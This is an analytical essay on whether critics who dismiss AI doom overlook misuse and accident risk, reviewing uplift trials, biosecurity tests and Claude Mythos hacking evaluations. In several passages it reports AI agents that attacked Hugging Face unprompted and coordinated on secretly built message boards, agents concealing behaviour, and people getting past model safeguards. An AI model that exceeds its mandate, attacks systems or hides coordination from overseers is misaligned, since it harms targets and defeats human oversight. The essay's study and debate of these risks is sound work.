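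Kapoor and Narayanan were at first fairly confident about society's preparedness for catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan described that preparedness as "We have work to do but we're on track." The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 made them less confident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they listed several things they had got wrong. The table compares the original essay with what they wrote that autumn.

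| Subject | April 2025 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Better tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders | AI agents may soon make widespread attacks possible, and defenders need help urgently |
| Company precautions | Market pressure will often be enough, and regulation should fill the gaps | They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions |
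| Where harm arises | Mainly when people put AI to use | Also while companies are developing and testing it |
| Military AI | Outside the scope of the essay | One of the specific risks that need their own defences |
| AI that improves AI | A gradual increase in automation is more likely than a sudden leap | Serious enough to measure regularly, although expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents |

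Kapoor and Narayanan still think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which is close to Khlaaf's view. Unlike her, they stress that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs new research. They would spend additional money on control (limits on what agents can do and ways to watch them) before alignment. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

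They think the incidents partly support their original view, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at concealing it and far from causing serious harm. This is some evidence that warnings will come before a disaster. But if other agents had concealed their behaviour well, nobody would know about them, so the known cases may make AI agents look clumsier than they are.

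In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and described its position in the debate. Their chart has one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's strongest critics share this outlook, because they see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

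Kapoor and colleagues' argument resembles the equivalence thesis because it attributes one belief to both doomers and boosters. But Bender and Hanna think both camps overrate the technology, while Kapoor and colleagues think both underrate institutions. Some people take only the institutional obstacles to AI seriously, and try to protect existing professions and rules from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues take these obstacles seriously too, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, to become a central one.

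### Flawed machines, reckless companies and gradual collapse

Other sceptics reached similar conclusions but proposed less detailed policies. In 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that a rogue superintelligence was very unlikely to kill everyone. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, giving people many chances to intervene.

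They still considered mass death from ordinary AI "a real possibility". If a government connected AI to its nuclear weapons, unexpected behaviour could kill millions, and they thought a flawed system was more likely to cause this than a brilliant one. They listed military misuse, mass surveillance and disinformation among the pressing dangers. Like Bender and Hanna, they feared that talk of superintelligence would distract people from such problems. But they supported some research on extinction, and objected only to making it a global priority. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so doubts about superintelligence also exist within the industry.

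Newport expects less severe harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a September 2026 response to Coxon and other Anthropic employees, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. But he thinks that people who believe they are racing to build one become careless about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's experiments to sending a fleet of untested self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one of them avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. He wants outside intervention because he no longer expects these companies to behave responsibly by themselves. Hindustan Times' *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026) also blames corporate recklessness, and proposes making AI companies liable for their products.

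On this account, belief in superintelligence can cause accidents even if superintelligence is a myth, so the critics have a practical reason to care about the idea. Newport's forecast of the damage is less convincing. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and takes the attack on Hugging Face as typical of what is coming. But one attack that did limited harm is weak evidence of how bad the results of such carelessness could be, particularly if the next target is a hospital network or a power grid.

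The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further than any of these writers, because she thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence without a takeover. She calls a takeover a "decisive" existential risk. In "accumulative" existential risk, smaller harms build up and weaken society. One can imagine a country where AI-generated lies have destroyed trust in officials and where banks and utilities depend on insecure software. A cyberattack that a healthier society would survive could then make it collapse.

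In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar shift of attention towards inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press. But Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on attackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what ordinary capitalism will do with AI and doubt that the result would be existential. This disagreement may not matter much for policy, since secure infrastructure and trusted institutions would help in either case.

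### What these sceptics think AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of Bender and Hanna's complaints about evidence. Like Alkhatib, they doubt that DeepMind's charity experiment measured anything dangerous. They also distrust benchmarks, because doing well on the bar exam shows that a model can recall the law, which is only a small part of a lawyer's job. Hanna made a similar objection to SWE-bench.

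These critics disagree about the technology itself. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology and cite studies in which it modestly benefited professionals in many occupations. Some critics of the industry dislike even this moderate position. Watters (2026) rejected the label "normal technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

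Where Narayanan and Kapoor have been wrong, they have tended to underestimate AI, as they have admitted about cybersecurity. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. Such mistakes make their timetable less reliable but strengthen the case for resilience, because defenders may have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

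The disagreement about capability helps explain why the two pairs of writers treat misuse so differently. Bender thinks models give a bomb-maker nothing new, so she sees no new danger to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor think models are useful and that terrorists and criminals will use them too. They would therefore want DNA orders screened and hospital computers secured even if they were certain nobody would ever build a superintelligence.

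## Does the argument assume that catastrophe requires superintelligence?

Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has a reason to lower their estimate of AI risk. How far they should lower it depends on how much of the risk comes from superintelligence. Let C stand for an AI catastrophe within some period, say the next thirty years, and S for someone building a superintelligence in that time. Then

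P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S)

where P(C | S) is the probability of a catastrophe if someone builds a superintelligence, and P(C | not S) is the probability if nobody does.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance of a superintelligence, a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if one exists, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from weaker systems if none does. The total chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10 percent. If critics then prove that superintelligence is impossible, the total falls only by half, because weaker systems still have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

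The result is different for extinction, because weaker systems are much less likely to kill everyone. The table repeats the calculation for both, again with invented numbers.

| | Any catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if someone builds a superintelligence | 30% | 20% |
| Probability if nobody does | 5% | 0.1% |
| Total if P(S) is 20% | 10% | About 4.1% |
| Total if P(S) is zero | 5% | 0.1% |

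On these numbers, a proof that superintelligence is impossible would remove almost all the risk of extinction but only half the risk of catastrophe. The proportions would change with other numbers. But a critic who wants to show that the total risk of catastrophe is nearly zero would still need the further premise that catastrophe requires superintelligence, meaning that P(C | not S) is also nearly zero.

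The critics may dislike this formula. Bender and Hanna reject estimates of p(doom), and Ball writes in *Prospect* that the real counter-argument is about framing, not "numbers or probabilities". But the formula holds for any numbers, and people who refuse to supply any still have to consider what could happen without a superintelligence. It also makes little difference if superintelligence is an incoherent idea, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, because all the risk would then come from other systems.

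More seriously, P(C | not S) depends on why superintelligence isn't coming. If it's because AI will soon stop improving, future systems will be about as useful to a weapon-maker as today's. If it's because no machine can excel at everything, a system could still become extremely good at biology or hacking. So two people who both think superintelligence is a myth can disagree completely about how much danger remains.

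### A narrow thesis and a wide one

Critics who call AI doom a myth could mean that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is a myth (the narrow thesis) or that catastrophic AI risk is (the wide thesis). The narrow thesis requires little more than rejecting superintelligence, but the wide thesis also requires the premise that weaker systems cannot cause catastrophe.

Most of the critics' published statements are narrow when read literally. Bender and Hanna's remark about thin or nonexistent evidence applies only to the doomers' own scenarios. Some statements are harder to classify. The Nation's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong* criticizes Sanders for responding to industry narratives that exaggerate what AI products can do, and those narratives might or might not include warnings about bioweapons.

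| Source | What it dismisses | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Con*, quoted by Bender and colleagues | "the scenarios they are raising the alarm about" | Narrow, if these scenarios are about rogue machines |
| Seymour in Jacobin | "This fantasy of malevolent AI superintelligence" | Narrow |
| Ball | The story that AI "could destroy humanity" | Narrow |
| Jones | Coxon's warning of extinction: "Evidence to back up the claim? None." | Narrow |
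| The Nation | "the deceptive arguments fed to us by the industry" | Could be either |
| Seymour on X, quoted by Phillips | AI risk, as "100 percent bullshit" | Wide |

Seymour's post on X is the clearest statement of the wide thesis, but he wrote it in response to Coxon and may have meant only extinction. He is more careful about his target in his Jacobin essay.

Bender can't consistently hold the wide thesis. She and Gebru wrote in their Guardian op-ed that faulty software had nearly brought about armageddon, so they think a catastrophe is possible without superintelligence. Her dismissal of weapons risk doesn't assume that catastrophe requires superintelligence, because she and Alkhatib argued separately that a book would help a bomb-maker just as much.

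The critics therefore state the wide thesis less often than a reader could take it away from their texts. A reader who is told that "doom" is a sales pitch, and who has heard bioweapons mentioned only in stories about killer machines, might reasonably conclude that the bioweapons are part of the pitch.

### How far the four arguments reach

The critics' arguments about origins, profit, capability and attention might supply the missing premise, if they also work against misuse and accidents.

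The argument from origins does not assume that catastrophe requires superintelligence. Gebru and Torres trace the fear of superintelligence to a movement that hoped for a posthuman utopia, but a bank regulator can worry about hackers without any view on posthumans. The review *"The AI Con" Con*, from the blog Bentham's Newsletter, mocks the link that Bender and Hanna draw between longtermism and eugenics through Julian Huxley, who coined "transhumanism". The reviewer remarks that if a eugenicist had coined the word "con", that would not discredit Bender and Hanna's book.

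The argument about profit concerns how far to trust a speaker. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, not more. Suppose he is right. The effect of a warning on a listener's beliefs is given by Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning | no danger)

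If companies would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. A listener who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent should keep it at 5 percent, and should lower it only if they think companies are more likely to warn when the danger isn't real. Distrust of the companies is therefore usually a reason to disregard the warning and look for evidence elsewhere, but not to conclude that the warning is false.

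Some warnings about misuse also embarrass the company that issues them. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a report on people who had repeatedly got around its safeguards. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists what they attempted, often successfully: cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, mass surveillance, and the development of conventional and biological weapons. A firm that wanted to look powerful could have chosen a story in which its safeguards worked. But fear of misuse can help firms that keep their models closed, because it is a reason to restrict rivals that let anyone download theirs.

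Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) separates the danger of AI from the motives for warning about it. The British foreign-policy institute wants people to take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with China. Dismissing the danger can also be profitable. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives for wanting AI unregulated have promoted the claim that AI safety is a "psyop". He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. Judging the danger by the money behind each side would therefore mean discounting both.

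The capability argument is the only one of the four that bears directly on P(C | not S), and it implies that misuse is less likely but accidents are more likely. Suppose that making a pathogen takes 20 steps, that a model gives the right instruction for each step 90 percent of the time, and that a beginner can't recognise the wrong ones. The chance that all 20 instructions are right is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the model is a poor tutor. Now suppose that an electricity company lets a model make 1,000 decisions a week about a power grid, and that it gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in a week is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. These numbers are also invented, and both calculations assume that mistakes are independent.

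If the tutor's accuracy improves to 99 percent per step, its chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to about 82 percent. A model with the same accuracy would make about ten mistakes a week running the grid. So a model can be good enough to help a terrorist but much too unreliable to control anything important.

Employers can replace good workers with bad software, so it is consistent to say that AI is useless and also that it will replace writers, though the reviewer at Bentham's Newsletter thinks otherwise. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* describes companies that claimed to have replaced staff with generative AI and later quietly rehired them or took on gig workers. Companies that make this mistake with writers get worse writing, but the same mistake in a control room could kill people. The critics' position on accidents is therefore coherent.

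The argument about attention concerns priorities. The mathematician Olle Häggström examines it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), an essay on the quarrel between AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms, and AI safety, which he defines by its focus on existential risk. He finds the quarrel lopsided because people in AI ethics often say that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", while complaints in the opposite direction are rare.

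Alarm about extinction could make people more interested in AI's effects generally, and some of that interest might go to bias and surveillance. Attention to one field would then not have to come at the other's expense. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that support this possibility. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year, though too much else was happening in AI to credit the increase to the letters. Friedrich avoided that problem by running an experiment, and found that people first exposed to concerns about AI safety were more willing to support work on ethical problems.

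Even if attention to one harm takes attention from another, the argument wouldn't show that misuse and accidents are unlikely. A government with few staff might sensibly deal with wrongful arrests before pathogens, but officials need some estimate of how dangerous the pathogens are to rank the two. The critics' preference for addressing present harms also favours work on cyberattacks, which criminals are already carrying out.

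Exposing hype corrects a belief but may not solve the problem behind it. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay by another critic of the industry, argues that if all the hype disappeared, "hardly any problem would be solved", because the trouble lies in the political projects that AI serves. That claim is a little too strong for accidents, because hype can persuade officials to trust a bad system. It describes misuse well, because a hacker who has found that a model works can use it regardless of the hype.

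### What the objectors add

Phillips finds the critics' suspicion understandable. The tech industry had already oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of disaster did not come true, including fears that tiny robots would turn the world into "grey goo" and that a particle accelerator would create black holes. But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolves were real. Phillips reads the fable as teaching people to check the evidence each time, because false alarms make them slow to respond to a real one.

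One of Phillips's false alarms, the millennium bug, is a doubtful example. Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years correcting the dates. A warning that people act on can look mistaken afterwards, so a record of disasters that never happened is less reassuring than it seems.

Phillips argues that the industry didn't invent the danger, mainly by pointing to people outside the industry who see it too. Besides the governor of the Bank of England, Phillips cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government agency that has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. They could still be wrong, and a security agency has some incentive to find threats, but neither sells AI, so the critics would have to answer them on the evidence. Phillips accepts the danger and also wants unions and government regulators to confront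 AI companies together, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the companies' politics.

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) connects rogue AI to misuse, a connection mostly missing from the critics' texts. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, coordinating on message boards they had secretly built. Futrelle writes that they were well organised and very persistent, but not superhumanly intelligent. Even if the agents didn't go rogue, malicious people could direct a similar swarm at government websites or at the industrial controllers that run water filtration plants.

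The possibility of misuse is awkward for critics who answered the incident by denying that models go rogue. If Salvaggio is right that people at OpenAI were responsible for the attack, other people could make similar choices on purpose. By blaming the machine's owners instead of the machine, he makes misuse easier to imagine.

Futrelle's scenario does have practical obstacles. An attacker would need a comparable model and enough computing power to run many copies of it, and breaking into a water plant's controller is not the same as poisoning a city. Futrelle also writes at length about warnings of a complete AI takeover, including one researcher's feeling that the incident was more than halfway to one. Readers who find such warnings absurd may stop reading before they get to the water plant scenario.

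Futrelle complains that a surprisingly large group of progressive critics dismissed the reports as marketing and never explained how a man who denounces his employer as he leaves is advertising for it. In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had complained more broadly that the left had largely refused to engage with AI and was leaving the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called this a "generational mistake". By September, Transformer's complaint was too sweeping, since Sanders had proposed his ban and *Jacobin* and *The Nation* were each publishing arguments on both sides.

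Most of the review at Bentham's Newsletter defends the claim that AI will become very powerful, so it is less useful on this question, but two of its points are relevant. Bender and Hanna talk of "sentient" machines, and the reviewer replies that a system trained to carry out long-term plans could kill people without being conscious. Bender and Hanna also object to work on alignment because it assumes that AI development is inevitable. The reviewer answers that people can want a plan for bioweapons without thinking them inevitable. But the review mentions bioweapons only in passing, and a reader who doubted its forecast of AI progress would find little else in it to worry about.

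Doomers can overlook these dangers too. Häggström lists bias, deepfakes, copyright, privacy and energy use among the concerns of AI ethics, and describes AI safety as concerned mainly with machines that could take control from humanity. Although he says the boundaries are loose, a terrorist using a chatbot doesn't fit clearly into either field, and neither does a faulty program in a power station. If specialists divide the subject this way, those in each field can easily assume that the other group is dealing with such catastrophes.

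Häggström also notes that people have paired the three camps in every possible way. In a public debate against Bengio and Tegmark in June 2023, LeCun, who wants faster progress, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Torres groups the safety camp with those who want to speed up AI, which is the equivalence thesis. Häggström grants that the heads of the leading laboratories fit this description. He would prefer an alliance of ethics and safety against acceleration. Misuse and accidents seem a natural subject for that alliance, because neither side would have to change its mind about superintelligence.

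Häggström's essay is less fair when it turns to motives. He suggests that people committed to social justice find it hard to make sense of a disaster that kills rich and poor alike. He labels this speculation, but critics do something similar when they explain belief in doom by ideology. His explanation also wouldn't apply to most catastrophes involving AI of modest capability, which would probably hurt poor people first. His complaint about evidence is better. Hinton once said that being overtaken by digital minds was a more serious threat than discrimination, and added that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström says Gebru and Torres quoted only the first part.

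### The claims the critics were answering

The critics' best defence is that they were answering the argument doomers made. Häggström's own argument for existential risk, for example, assumes that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans at whatever it takes to conquer the world, that they can do so fairly soon, and that its goals may turn out to be very different from ours. A critic who refutes the first assumption has refuted this argument and doesn't also have to refute a separate one about terrorists.

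Other prominent doomers also focus on superintelligence. It is the "it" in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Coxon warned about a race towards it. Even when doomers mention biological weapons, they often imagine an AI using them. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), whose subtitle distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, begins by quoting the bioweapon attack from *AI 2027*. Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted such scenarios since at least 2018. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. An essay that disputes such an estimate has to be mostly about superintelligence.

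The defence also shifts some of the responsibility to people who present AI danger almost entirely as a matter of superintelligence, because they encourage their audience to think that the danger will disappear if the prospect of superintelligence does. Doomers who also fear misuse have a reason to argue separately that misuse is dangerous.

But many of them had done so, and critics could have read the results. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that warns against advanced AI, says that such systems could greatly increase the ability of terrorists and rogue states to cause harm with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In April 2026, The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* raised misuse with left-wing readers. It described a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which AI agents did most of the work, before turning to the risk from the technology itself. Anthropic's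 report on misuse came out in the same week as Coxon's posts.

Coxon's posts had a huge audience, so critics who wanted to calm worried readers had good reason to start with extinction. This defence works well for Seymour's and Ball's essays, which respond to Coxon and Hubinger by name. It works less well for Bender and Hanna's podcast, because they had seen weapons and cyberattacks raised in DeepMind's paper and California's SB 1047. It also doesn't excuse anyone who answers a claim about extinction and then calls AI risk in general bullshit.

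## How strong the evidence on misuse is

Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. Extinction is hard to study because there is no superintelligence to test. Misuse is easier to study because researchers can measure how much today's models improve people's performance on part of a dangerous task. Evidence on misuse therefore does exist, but its strength depends on the claim. There is good evidence that models help people attack software and plan laboratory work, but much less that a chatbot would enable a beginner to make a pathogen.

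### How researchers measure uplift

In an uplift trial, as in a drug trial, researchers usually assign people at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task and can use the internet, but only one can use AI. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. The comparison tests Alkhatib's claim that a book or a search engine would help a weapon-maker just as much. The task is always a substitute for making a weapon, such as writing a plan or doing laboratory work with harmless materials.

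The early results supported the sceptics. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written with the internet alone. That month OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Alkhatib's dismissal five months later was in line with the published trials, but models have improved a great deal since.

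### Written tests

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio designed around problems that come up in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a model called Beam scores 52 percent, tying for third place among 13 models with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets people download its models. Companies that monitor their users are therefore no longer the only ones whose models have this ability.

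The virologists' score understates their knowledge, because each question has several statements and people get credit only if they pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If mistakes are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly 74 percent of the time would get a five-statement question entirely right about 22 percent of the time (0.74^5). Someone who judges each statement correctly 88 percent of the time would score about 53 percent. The models did outperform the virologists, but scoring more than twice as high doesn't mean they have twice the expertise.

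Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI helps beginners with dual-use biology tasks. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, worked on longer computer tasks either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. AI made participants 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, beginners with AI beat the experts. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the models' safeguards.

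Ten people is a small group for the written questions, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Models working alone also often outscored the people using them, so the beginners weren't getting the best out of the models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar effect when it asked people to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the AI group would have. The institute also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory, so its standard of feasibility doesn't rest only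 on the graders' opinions.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other had only the internet. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

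The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Very few did, with or without AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the central tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

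The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for nearly every intermediate step, more of its members got that far. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

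The trial found "no significant difference", but so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The result is good evidence against a large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. According to METR, most were surprised by it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

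Other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its internal studies, novices with AI had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gave few details, and the heavier users may have been more diligent. In the Massachusetts trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

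That trial also weakens the argument that beginners lack the necessary laboratory skills. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project, whereas a terrorist would need to find a laboratory and complete the whole project.

### Why tests and laboratory results differ

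A model can score highly on a test and still give beginners little help in the laboratory. On a test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical language, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, ask a useful question and recognise a bad answer. In the Massachusetts trial, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials when participants had to join pieces of DNA. Participants with AI ordered their materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones.

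Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The trial did not test future beginners, who may use AI better, or trained biologists, who could already catch many of the mistakes that misled these participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also finds limited evidence that AI provides uplift beyond what the internet offers, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

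### The trials behind Anthropic's safeguards

AI companies run their own trials, and Anthropic has published the most about them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards against help with weapons, partly because of a trial described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. It gave none of the six other developers it assessed credit for such a trial.

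Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot in 2024 in which eight people did basic tasks. The pilot found no sign of uplift, though both groups did surprisingly well. The company called its new safeguards a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that Claude would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, found the planning trial hard to interpret. Anthropic hadn't published its grading scheme, and one of its thresholds for concern was a fivefold improvement on an internet score of 25 percent. That would be 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100. They concluded that the companies' evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. This is close to the critics' charge, but Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified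 because the evaluations couldn't rule out the danger either.

Anthropic gave more detail in April 2026, in the technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos averaged 4.3 mistakes, against 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. A group using an even older model had averaged 5.6, though it had an extra day, so small differences between groups of this size don't mean much.

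More than a dozen experts also rated how much Mythos would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model provided specific information that would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not provide the kind of help that novel weapons would require. It reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

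### Claude Mythos and hacking

Mythos Preview became famous for hacking. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and was a leap forward in finding and exploiting them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* lists examples, such as a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser. Only about 50 organisations received access at first.

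Khlaaf's complaint about "purposely vague language" was partly about missing numbers. In an article that the AI Now Institute quotes, she pointed out that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with existing security tools or said how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. She also thought the restricted release kept outside experts from checking the claims. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* added that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews, and that many of the flaws were in older software or impossible to exploit.

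A sample of 198 can be large enough. If reviewers had picked the reports at random and confirmed 90 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. How Anthropic chose the sample and whether attackers could use the flaws matter more than the sample's size, so Khlaaf's requests were reasonable.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It separated finding a flaw from exploiting one, since an attacker has to do both. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into an index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests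 where both models scored close to the maximum.

The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

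The best comparison with existing tools came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose developers had reportedly already checked its code with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier scanners. This supports Khlaaf's doubts about the claim that Mythos was a leap forward in finding flaws. The evidence on false alarms is more favourable to Anthropic, since curl's developers and the internet company Cloudflare both found that Mythos raised few. One reason is that the model can often test a suspected flaw by building an attack that exploits it.

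The UK government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with the largest gains in simulated attacks with many steps. A newer version later became the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A real company may be harder to attack than a simulated one, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July without anyone telling them to.

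The immediate consequences were smaller than many people had feared. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said that people still had to direct the models and check their results. But a quiet month is little evidence of what criminals would do with Mythos, because they didn't have it. GPT-5.5, which was more widely available, is a better test, and its release didn't lead to a catastrophe either.

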